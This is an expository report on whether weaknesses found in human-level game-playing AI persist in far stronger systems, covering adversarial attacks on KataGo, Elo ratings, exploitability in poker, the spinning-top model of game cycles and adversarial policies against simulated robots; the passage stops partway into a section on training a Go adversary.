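# Whether findings from game-playing AI of about human strength hold for far stronger systems

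## The question, and how the strength of a game-playing system is measured

Since the early days of artificial intelligence, researchers have used programs that play games such as chess, Go, backgammon and poker to study how machines make decisions. Much of what they found about how these programs fail, and how well people do when working with them, concerns programs that were weaker than good human players or about as strong. In several games the best programs are now far stronger than any human player, and it is unclear which of the older findings still hold for them.

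Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a weakness found in less capable systems also appears in a superhuman one. In earlier experiments with simulated robots, researchers had trained an opponent (the adversary) solely to beat one particular robot (the victim). The adversary used only the actions open to any player, and it could often win just by causing small changes in what the victim did. The victims were the best of their kind but still performed well below human level, so it was unclear whether such weaknesses were a general property of the way these systems learn or "simply an artifact of insufficiently capable policies". A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system picks its next move. Wang and colleagues turned to Go, the board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory,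 and trained an adversary that beat a leading program even at settings stronger than any human player.

One possible answer, which this report calls the insufficient-capability explanation, is that failures fade as programs improve. On this view, a weak program loses to an odd strategy because, like a beginner, it has not yet learned the game, and more training would fix this. The view is reasonable because most of the programs at issue learn by self-play, improving against copies of themselves that exploit their mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

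The opposing view is that the failures persist because the training method causes them. A program that trains only against itself has its mistakes corrected only in the positions that it and its copies reach, so it could become extremely strong in those positions and remain very weak in others. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced the type of neural network in a Go program, found that the same weakness remained, and named self-play as a likely remaining cause.

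The question may also have no single answer, because the findings are of different kinds. A program that misplays a common endgame will probably stop doing so with more training, since the endgame keeps coming up. But a misjudgement of a position that almost never arises might persist through any amount of ordinary training. How much a human partner adds to a program presumably depends on how far apart the two are in strength, whatever the training method. If so, we have to ask of each finding whether it transfers upward, that is, whether it also holds for a much stronger system than the one it was established on.

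Opinion was split before anyone had run the experiment on a top Go program. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalls that a number of people told him he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses so obviously existed that there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. This account relies on Gleave's memory (he has said he wishes he had done a survey) and covers only people who chose to comment, but it suggests that neither outcome was certain beforehand. Gleave had expected weaknesses to exist but did not know how hard they would be to find, and he came away thinking that robustness improves less with scale than he had supposed.

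### How a program like KataGo chooses a move

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. David Wu had released it in 2019. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play, and most of the terms needed to discuss strength come from this design.

KataGo has one neural network with two main outputs. Given a position, the policy head produces a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play using only this network, by choosing each move from the policy head's probabilities. This is what "no search" means, and it is roughly like a person playing on intuition.

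Normally the program also looks ahead, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step moving to the continuation c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined beneath c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for that move, S is the number of positions examined from the point where the choice arises, and S(c) is the number examined beneath c. The constant α sets how much the search explores. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far. The right-hand term favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search explores them. At the opponent's turns the signs flip, since the opponent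 wants the lowest value. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages above it.

Each such pass is called a visit (or playout). After the allotted number of visits, the program picks a move, and the more visits a move received, the more likely the program is to pick it. A larger allotment lets the program look ahead more and play better.

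KataGo also uses search in training. It plays games against itself with search switched on, then adjusts the policy head to predict the search's results and the value head to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better training targets. The original KataGo overtook earlier strong programs after the equivalent of 513 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained for the equivalent of more than 10,000 such days.

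KataGo's strength depends on the number of visits and on the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in its training. KataGo's developers publish the whole history of checkpoints. An experimenter can therefore keep the design and training method fixed, vary the strength from that of a decent professional to far beyond any human, and see whether a failure goes away.

### Elo ratings, and what they assume

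To turn those dials meaningfully one needs a scale. The usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each player a number such that the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the result between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws the expected score is the probability of winning. If a player is rated 400 points above the opponent, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should win about ten games for every one lost. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, to a hundred to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where K is a constant that sets how much recent games count.

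The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, the formula therefore assumes that A beats C about 99 times in 100, even if they have never met. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Results among Go players and programs mostly fit the formula, so the scale is useful. But nearly every comparison of KataGo with people relies on this assumption to link them through intermediate opponents, because KataGo has not played rated tournament games against the world's best players.

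### How strong is KataGo?

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the newest KataGo network without search by starting from ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals using 80,000 visits per move. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90 percent of its games against the strongest living player, then rated 3845, and so placed it 400 points higher, at 4245. The strongest network from the original KataGo work was slightly better than ELF OpenGo at equal search, so they gave it the same rating at 80,000 visits. They then played the newest network without search against that older KataGo network at 1,600 visits. The newest network won 27 of 3,200 games, which implies a gap of about 823 points. They extrapolated that increasing the older network's search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits would add another 834 points. Subtracting both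 figures from 4245 gives the newest network a rating of about 2588 without search, which they call the level of a weak professional.

Every link can slip. Wang and colleagues point out that a 20–0 record does not establish a 90 percent win rate: the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 83 percent. By the Elo formula, 83 percent is worth a lead of some 277 points instead of 400, so this step alone could push all the figures down by more than 100. (Two of the four professionals also stood outside the world's top 20.)

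The other, more direct method used rankings on KGS, an online Go server. Bots running a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, among human players who appear in the European top 100. These rankings are biased in both directions. People play less carefully online than in tournaments, which makes the bots look stronger than they are. But some human accounts may be using programs to cheat, which would make the bots look weaker. People can also play the same unchanging bot repeatedly until they find something that works, which lowers the bot's ranking and is, in effect, a small adversarial attack.

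Wang and colleagues measured gains of 325 points over the no-search figure with 8 visits, 1,063 with 64 and 1,762 with 512. That is roughly 240 points for each doubling of search between 8 and 512 visits. The table lists their figures, some from the first version of their paper and some from a revision, along with the threshold that Tseng and colleagues use.

| KataGo's search per move | Estimated strength | Source |
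|---|---|---|
| None | 2500 (first version) or 2588 (revision); a top-100 European player | Wang and colleagues |
| 8 visits | 2913; within the world's top 750 | Wang and colleagues, revision |
| 64 visits | 3563; within the world's top 20 | Wang and colleagues, first version |
| 64 visits | the threshold of superhuman play | Tseng and colleagues |
| Above 128 visits | superhuman | Wang and colleagues, revision |
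| 512 visits | 4350; over 500 points above the top human | Wang and colleagues, revision |

One estimate therefore places KataGo at 64 visits among the world's top 20 players, while another places it at the point where superhuman play begins. Its rating of 3563 under the first estimate is 282 points below the top human's 3845, a gap that a little more than one doubling of search would close at 240 points per doubling. The disagreement matters for any result obtained at 64 visits, where the program might win half its games against the world's best player or only one in six. It hardly matters at 512 visits, and Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against KataGo at up to ten million visits.

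The strength of other programs is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues also tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits, which another team had attacked at about the same time and which had never played KataGo or any person. Starting from Pachi, an open-source program of known amateur strength, they got Elo ratings of 3813 and 3419, depending on Pachi's settings. Starting from the much weaker GnuGo, they got 3174. A fourth estimate, based on the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, put the copy slightly above Lee. Under the Elo formula, the copy would be expected to score about 2 percent against the world's top player at the lowest of these ratings and about 45 percent at the highest. It therefore remains unclear whether that attack succeeded against a superhuman program.

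### "Human-level" and "superhuman"

The term "human-level" is part of the difficulty, because it covers everyone from a casual amateur to a world champion. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, as *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) pointed out, and backgammon programs took about two to cross a similar range. A failure in a "human-level" chess program could therefore come from almost any point in forty years of progress. Descriptions of strength can vary even within a single paper. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo without search as "competitive with top professionals" in the body of their text and as a weak professional in the appendix. It is better to say each time whether amateurs, professionals or champions are meant.

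A deeper objection is that people and programs do not play under the same conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest can be uneven. The two sides may receive different inputs, such as pixels on a screen or a list of every object in the game, and may differ in how quickly and precisely they can act. They may also differ in how long they have played, what compiled knowledge they can consult, and how much computing power they have. Unlike programs, people get tired and nervous. Common sense usually favours the person, who already knows to collect coins and avoid dragons.

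DeepMind ran into the problem of inputs with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat two professionals behind closed doors while able to observe the whole visible map at once. The developers then required it to move a camera as a human must, and it lost a live match to one of the same two players. Inputs and outputs matter much less in board games, since a robot arm would not make a program better at Go, but the other differences remain. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison is possible without building something equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They do not think this makes game results worthless, and the results can still be useful here, since a rating gap of several hundred points is informative even if part of it comes from the program never getting tired. But their argument does imply that a program described as "human-level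 at Go" does not necessarily understand Go as well as a human of that rating. A good deal of the surprise at KataGo's failures seems to come from assuming that it does.

"Superhuman" has a natural threshold, the best human player, but researchers still have to show that a program has passed it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is a careful recent example. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. Straka and colleagues ran their agent on the game's public one-against-one ladder for two months and call it superhuman based on four results. The agent finished first in all ten weekly standings. It also came first under all six rating settings they used to recompute everyone's ratings from the period's 173,776 ranked games; among players with at least 100 games,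 its lead was statistically secure under five of the six. It won 82.5 percent of its rated games and had a winning record against every band of opponents. It also beat the two strongest humans, 189–67 and 32–18.

This is much better evidence of strength relative to people than the chain of inference for KataGo, because people played the games. It also shows that a program can be called superhuman with only a modest lead. By the Elo formula, the two match results correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points, and the best human still won more than a quarter of the games. KataGo at 512 visits, with its estimated lead of 500 points, should lose only about one game in twenty to the top professional. Both programs are superhuman, but only KataGo is far stronger than people, and an argument about what happens to failures at great strength needs evidence from programs like it.

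### Average-case and worst-case strength

All these measures have something else in common. They record how a program does against the opponents it happened to meet. Write u(p, q) for the expected score of policy p against opponent q. A rating summarises the average of u(p, q) over some population of opponents, such as the users of a server or a set of rival programs. This is average-case strength. Worst-case strength is the minimum of u(p, q) over every possible opponent q, including one that somebody has built specifically to beat p and that loses to everybody else. (Exploitability, the standard theoretical measure, is a way of expressing this worst case.)

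The two numbers can differ greatly. When OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program for four days in 2019, the program won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one human team beat it ten times in a row. That team's wins barely change the program's average, but they are the most interesting results for anyone who wants to know how it fails.

Average-case strength is easy to estimate by playing many games. Worst-case strength can't be measured directly in a game as large as Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states, because nobody can search through all opponents. Researchers can instead train one adversary and see how often it wins. If it succeeds, the worst case is at least that bad, but a failure doesn't rule out adversaries that the search missed. Tseng and colleagues therefore settled for two practical aims for a robust Go program: it should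 not make mistakes that humans can easily correct, and an adversary trained with little compute should not be able to beat it reliably.

This distinction underlies a dispute that began in February 2023, after Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team that attacked KataGo, learned the adversary's strategy and beat KataGo with it himself. An essay titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it, wherever they learned the method. The essayist had first described Go as no longer "solved", but dropped this and kept the claim about "superhuman" after readers objected that a solved game is one whose outcome under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go. In support of the remaining claim, players have always prepared for particular opponents, lately with computers, and the match score does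 not record who found the winning idea.

Critics in the discussion that followed replied that a training process had found this idea, not the people. The process used roughly 7 to 14 percent of the computation that went into KataGo and had unlimited practice against a copy of the victim. One critic suggested that if someone had the same access to a simulated Magnus Carlsen and then beat the real one, it would be doubtful whether that person deserved the credit. The essayist answered that a generally weak player could not exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play, whereas such a player can exploit KataGo's. That seems to me the stronger point, because it concerns the flaw itself rather than who discovered it.

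The attackers' adversary, which was not trained against ELF OpenGo, beat it in 3.5 percent of games. One of the attackers calculated that a player who scored 3.5 percent against the world's top human would have a rating of about 3245 and rank in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the adversary's score implies that it is at least that good, yet it loses to weak amateurs. A single rating cannot describe the strength of such a player, and the ratings of programs that lose to it do not reveal their weakness either.

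Both sides of the dispute accept the same game results, and much of their disagreement is about whether "superhuman" refers to the average case or the worst case. The word usually means stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, and KataGo with a few hundred visits comfortably meets that standard. The usual meaning is also more practical. If a program had to be free of exploitable weaknesses to count as superhuman, every program that loses to a trick would by definition not yet be capable enough, and the claim that such losses are due to insufficient capability could never be shown to be false. Testing that claim requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the failure in question.

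## What theory predicts about weaknesses as skill rises

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a player can fail, and it gives some reason to expect failures to disappear as skill rises. The measure applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, let the players swap seats between games so that neither has an advantage, and write u(p, q) for the average payoff of policy p against policy q. (A payoff of u is the same as an expected score of (1 + u)/2 on the scale that ratings use.)

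A best response to p, written b(p), is a policy that earns as much as possible against p. The value of the game, v, is the most that a policy can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does:

v = max_p min_q u(p, q)

With seats swapped, v is zero. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the gap between this value and what a policy earns against its best response:

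ε(p) = v − u(p, b(p))

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game, each policy in such a pair guarantees the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero. No opponent can beat it on average, though it may not win much from weak opponents.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a player instead plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other two moves 30 percent each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, earning 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game on average. Always playing rock would earn 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors would earn 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because constant scissors beats it every time, but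 it still beats this player. Against a group of opponents who together play the three moves equally often, the player who favors rock breaks even, so the average result doesn't reveal the bias.

### Why weaknesses should vanish in principle

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, a way of finding an equilibrium through repeated play. Each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock might then play paper twice and scissors three times. The runs keep getting longer, but each move's share of the total approaches one third.

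Brown's method needs a table of every complete strategy, which is exponentially large for a game with many moves. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapts the method to game trees. One of the paper's two versions works through the whole tree in every round. It is equivalent to Brown's original, so the proof of convergence also applies to it, but the computation it needs grows linearly instead of exponentially. People who say that idealised self-play ends in an unexploitable policy have results like this in mind.

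Search offers another route to perfect play. In a finite game with no hidden information, a program that could examine every continuation to the end could work backwards to find the best move at each point, without having learned anything. KataGo's search approaches this in the limit. Its formula for picking continuations includes an exploration term that, for a move not being visited, grows with the square root of the total number of visits. Every move to which the network gives any probability therefore eventually gets visited, and keeps getting visits as the search continues. Inferior moves take up a shrinking share of the visits, and the averages tend towards the correct values even if the network's first estimates were badly wrong.

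Both arguments favour the insufficient-capability explanation, since they put a program that keeps training and searching on its way to a policy without weaknesses.

### What real training leaves out

However, real programs are far from the idealised ones. Go is so large that even computation that grows only linearly with the size of the game is impractical, so training has to sample. Heinrich and colleagues' other version does sample, and the support for it comes from poker experiments, in which they report that it reached approximate equilibria. Not every method that samples gets close to an equilibrium. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Self-play In Imperfect-information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) combined fictitious play with neural networks. Their program approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, while common reinforcement learning methods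 diverged.

Fictitious play also responds to the average of all past play, and the guarantee covers only that average. In the simplest kind of self-play, a program trains against its latest copy and keeps the latest result. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game but still has an exploitability of 1.

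The convergence proof also assumes a player that computes exact best responses, which requires setting its behaviour separately and correctly in every position. A network does not do this, because training corrects it only in the positions that come up.

The formula also shows how slowly search approaches its limit. Suppose the constant α is 1, the network gives the right reply a probability of one in 10,000, and this reply looks worse than the favourite by 0.5. The search will then first try it after roughly 25 million visits. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with up to ten million visits. Even after the search tries the move, the network may misjudge the resulting position, and the search then has to overcome that error too.

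The proofs show that an unexploitable policy exists and that certain procedures eventually reach it, but not how exploitable a program is after a given amount of ordinary training. As Wang and colleagues point out, a professional-level Go program could plausibly, beforehand, have been close to equilibrium, in which case even the best opponent could have gained only a small margin.

### Cycles, and why self-play depends on their absence

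Rock-paper-scissors defeats simple self-play because its results form a cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out how far the problem extends to other games. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive if agent v tends to beat agent w and changes sign when the two swap places. They prove that every such function is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part each agent has a rating f, and the result is just the difference:

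φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, so each agent's average result is zero. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic, while a game that follows the Elo formula has no cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real games on a spectrum between these extremes.

Self-play relies on the transitive part. It trains each new version to beat the previous one, on the assumption that it will then beat all the earlier ones. If the cyclic part is large, a program can improve against one opponent while getting worse against others, and make no overall progress. Balduzzi and colleagues showed this in Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing limited forces among several battlefields, where training against a varied population of opponents greatly outperformed self-play.

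They also point out that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed. Someone who has seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper is simply the better move. This matters for Go because a long record of orderly results among people and programs can't rule out a cycle that includes an opponent nobody has faced yet.

### The spinning-top model

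Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that in most games people enjoy, cycles become rare as players improve. If so, self-play would be safest at the level of the strongest programs. They represent a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point, where height is skill and width is how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because losing to everything takes some skill, so few strategies do it. The middle is wide because there are many styles of mediocre play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Higher up, the shape narrows towards the equilibrium, and results depend more on skill than on style.

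In the strict version of the model, strategies divide into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so any cycle lies within a single layer. From the top down, the layers get larger until some middle level and then get smaller.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist. Suppose two Go players each begin by filling their own half of the board. The order in which a player places the stones can encode about 1,000 bits, which is enough to announce an identity number. Each player then looks up both numbers in a table that lists who is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. Any table will work, so one can be chosen that makes at least 2^1000 strategies form a cycle. These strategies are weak because they lose on purpose whenever the table requires it, and no human would play them. The construction puts cycles in the middle of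 the spinning top, but its narrowing at higher skill remains a hypothesis.

The support for that hypothesis is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 search programs for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The programs differed in search depth and random seed, and some were designed to lose. The researchers played them all against each other and measured the width at each level by Nash clustering, which puts the strategies that appear in an equilibrium of the whole collection into the first cluster, removes them, and repeats the process on the rest until none are left. The clusters were largest at middling strength and small near the top. For tic-tac-toe, they also calculated a lower bound on the length of the longest cycle without using the sampled programs, and it fell rapidly as the players searched further ahead.

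These are very small games, though. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, and the deepest searches looked nine moves ahead, so the strongest players in that experiment were perfect. Nobody has a perfect player for full-size Go. Also, none of these search programs had trained to beat a particular opponent.

One of Czarnecki and colleagues' data sets did include opponents trained to find flaws. It came from AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, whose developers trained a league of 900 agents, including "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the others. The same bulging shape appeared, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that it describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. They also note that cycles began to emerge as the exploiters joined the league, which fits Balduzzi and colleagues' warning because the cycles appeared when some agents were looking for flaws. Czarnecki and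 colleagues expected learning algorithms to suffer more from cycles than people do, citing the exploits that human players had found in OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

The model also implies that, in a strictly layered game, a form of fictitious play with a fixed number of opponents will reach the top if that number is at least the size of the widest layer it has to pass through. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, small populations cycled, while large enough ones converged to the best strategy in almost every case. Self-play amounts to a population of one, which is enough only if there are no cycles to get through. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that programs with built-in search start at a high skill level, where the layers are already narrow, which would explain why self-play has worked so well in Go.

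### Cycles among human players

Programs may play differently from people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and computed how each band scored against every other. They then applied Nash clustering and counted cycles of three bands. By both measures, cycles were most common between ratings of 1300 and 1700, roughly where most players are, and became rarer above and below. The shape was the same in every year from 2013 to 2020. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for xiangqi (Chinese chess), includes a similar analysis of more than 10,000 online games, in which cycles were also strongest at middle ratings.

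This is weaker support than the size of the data suggests. Each band is an average over all its players, which hides any player with an unusual style who beats stronger opponents. And if the data had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that the Elo formula predicts. That formula can't produce a cycle, so the method tends to find fewer cycles where games are scarce, as they are at the highest ratings. Some of the narrowing may come from this. The researchers also drew 120,000 Lichess games a month, or 1.44 million a year, from a database of over two billion.

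Even if the shape is right, it describes ordinary club players and masters who play whoever the server pairs them with, and all of them are far weaker than today's engines. Hardly any of them spend months learning to beat one opponent if it means losing to everyone else.

### A cycle that ratings cannot express

Someone did exactly that to KataGo. In 1,000 games, an adversary trained only to beat it won 97.3 percent while KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Inverting the Elo formula gives the lead that this implies:

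d = 400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 points

KataGo's estimated rating is 4350 with only 512 visits, so to account for its wins over KataGo, the adversary would have to be rated at least 4970, more than 1,100 points above the best human. A player rated 2,000 points below the adversary would still rank in the world's top 750, and the rating formula predicts that this player would beat the adversary once in 100,000 games. Yet Wang and colleagues report that human novices beat the adversary.

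No set of ratings can fit all three results, because they form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. The adversary's calculated rating would depend entirely on its opponents, and would be superhuman if it played only KataGo but a beginner's if it played only people.

Exploitability is still well defined despite the cycle. An opponent that wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo and loses the rest earns 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 points a game, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. By this measure, the rock-lover, at 0.1, is much closer to perfect play in its own game than KataGo is in Go.

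Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the spinning-top model, which seemed to imply that comparisons involving programs as strong as KataGo would be mostly free of cycles. Whether the result refutes the model depends on what "near the top" means.

Sanjaya and colleagues measure height as success against ordinary opponents, using ratings or the share of other strategies beaten. By that measure, KataGo was as near the top as any Go program in 2022, and the prediction failed. KataGo, the adversary and the novice form a cycle, so strict layering would have to put all three in the same layer, and a layer that holds both a superhuman program and a novice indicates very little about skill. Nash clustering is consistent with the cycle, because it claims only that a cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one. A single member of a low cluster may still beat a member of a higher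 one, so Nash clustering doesn't guarantee that any individual program is safe from weaker opponents.

Height can instead mean closeness to equilibrium, which is where Czarnecki and colleagues place the tip of the top. KataGo's exploitability of 0.946 then puts it far below the tip, which is consistent with the model. This seems the fairer reading of their geometry, and it matches their evidence, since the strongest tic-tac-toe players had reached the end of the scale. But it makes the prediction nearly true by definition. Closeness to equilibrium is low exploitability, so the model would predict that weaknesses are rare among players who have few weaknesses, and a high rating would be little help in identifying those players.

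The insufficient-capability explanation is true by definition if capability means freedom from weaknesses. It becomes interesting only if exploitability falls as ordinary playing strength rises, and falls fast enough to matter. Researchers can compute exploitability in poker but not in Go.

### Exploitability in poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em fixes the size of every bet, so the game has only about 9 × 10^17 states. Even so, visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of this work, mainly by grouping situations that look the same to an observer who can't see the private cards. Their calculation took 76 days of processor time, or a little over a day on 72 processors, and gave the first exact exploitability figures for serious competition programs.

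The table shows five programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. On this scale, a strong professional aims to win at least 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
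| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

The top four programs are almost even head to head, but their exploitability varies threefold. The program that ranked first is more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO, the most exploitable of the four, won the competition's other event, which rewarded the highest total winnings against all opponents.

Beating professionals didn't require low exploitability. Polaris won a match against professional players in 2008, yet each of the five strategies it switched between was exploitable for between 227 and 264, over four times what a professional hopes to win. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win anything like these amounts. That is a fair reason not to worry about a human opponent, but it is less reassuring when an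 attacker can practise against a copy of the program.

The same calculations also give the best support in poker for the view that progress removes weaknesses. The University of Alberta's programs became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010. Programs at the time solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, and better computers and algorithms let the researchers group hands more finely. For each of four ways of simplifying the game, solving a larger version produced a less exploitable program.

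Training for longer on the same simplified game had a different effect. The program kept getting closer to perfect in the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game, meaning how much it could lose to the best opponent, fell quickly at first and then began a slow, steady rise. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. The problem was that the program had trained on too crude a model of the game, not that it had trained too little.

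No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, is too large for exploitability, the most any opponent could win from a program, to be calculated exactly. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built an opponent that tracks which hands the program might hold and picks the bet that looks best one step ahead. Its winnings set a lower limit on the program's exploitability. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them and two older entrants, and found that each could be exploited for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable in these tests.

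Lisý and Bowling also found that attacking a program can understate its weakness. They tested a program that kept full information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When they restricted their attacking opponent to those same sizes, it lost 536 a hand, even though an exact calculation put the program's exploitability in that restricted game at 90. When they allowed the opponent 56 options, including bets the program had never considered, it won 2,403 a hand.

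Poker is an imperfect guide to Go. Its cards are hidden, so good play requires unpredictability. Czarnecki and colleagues found that a toy version called Kuhn poker doesn't have the spinning-top shape, because the clusters seem to keep growing as players get stronger. The no-limit programs also came before any program had beaten top professionals at no-limit poker, so they aren't evidence of what happens far above human strength.

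In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, reducing its strategy's exploitability almost to zero. This took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy took 11 terabytes to store. It is the clearest case of a weakness that nearly disappeared with enough computation, but the algorithm had a convergence guarantee and the game has only about 10^14 decision points. Go has about 10^172 positions, far too many to store a strategy for each one.

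## Experiments that attack Go programs at increasing strength

Researchers test a Go program's worst-case performance by training an adversary to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues developed this approach on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Later teams used similar methods on Go programs ranging in strength from a weak professional to far beyond any human player.

### Simulated robots

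The robots play two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In two sumo games, humanoids or four-legged "ants" try to make each other fall. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Another team had trained the victims by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

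Gleave and colleagues froze a victim so that it no longer learned, and trained a new opponent against it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The opponent got a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It could play the victim as often as it liked but could not inspect the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training.

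In You Shall Not Pass, this adversary won 86 percent of its games, while an ordinary blocker won 47 percent. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. In humanoid sumo, falling loses the game, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

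Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary's posture caused the falls by blinding the runner, fixing its information about the opponent at a typical starting position. Blinding raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent, but the blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary. Strange behavior alone did not explain the adversary's success. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they did much better in Kick and Defend.

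These results did not show what would happen to a much more skilled victim. A simulated runner that falls over when its inputs are unusual may just be bad at balancing. These victims also acted directly on their network's output, without a search that might have caught mistakes first.

One comparison suggested a cause other than lack of skill. Adversaries won far less often in ant sumo, where 15 of the victim's inputs describe the opponent's joints, than in humanoid sumo, where 24 do. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this from the theory that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its input. However, a four-legged body is presumably also harder to knock over, which could explain some of the difference. If the theory is right, skill alone would not protect a program, and Go would be a good place to look for the same weakness because the opponent places about half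 the stones.

### Training an adversary for Go

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by combining this method with KataGo's own training procedure, but replaced self-play with games against a frozen KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

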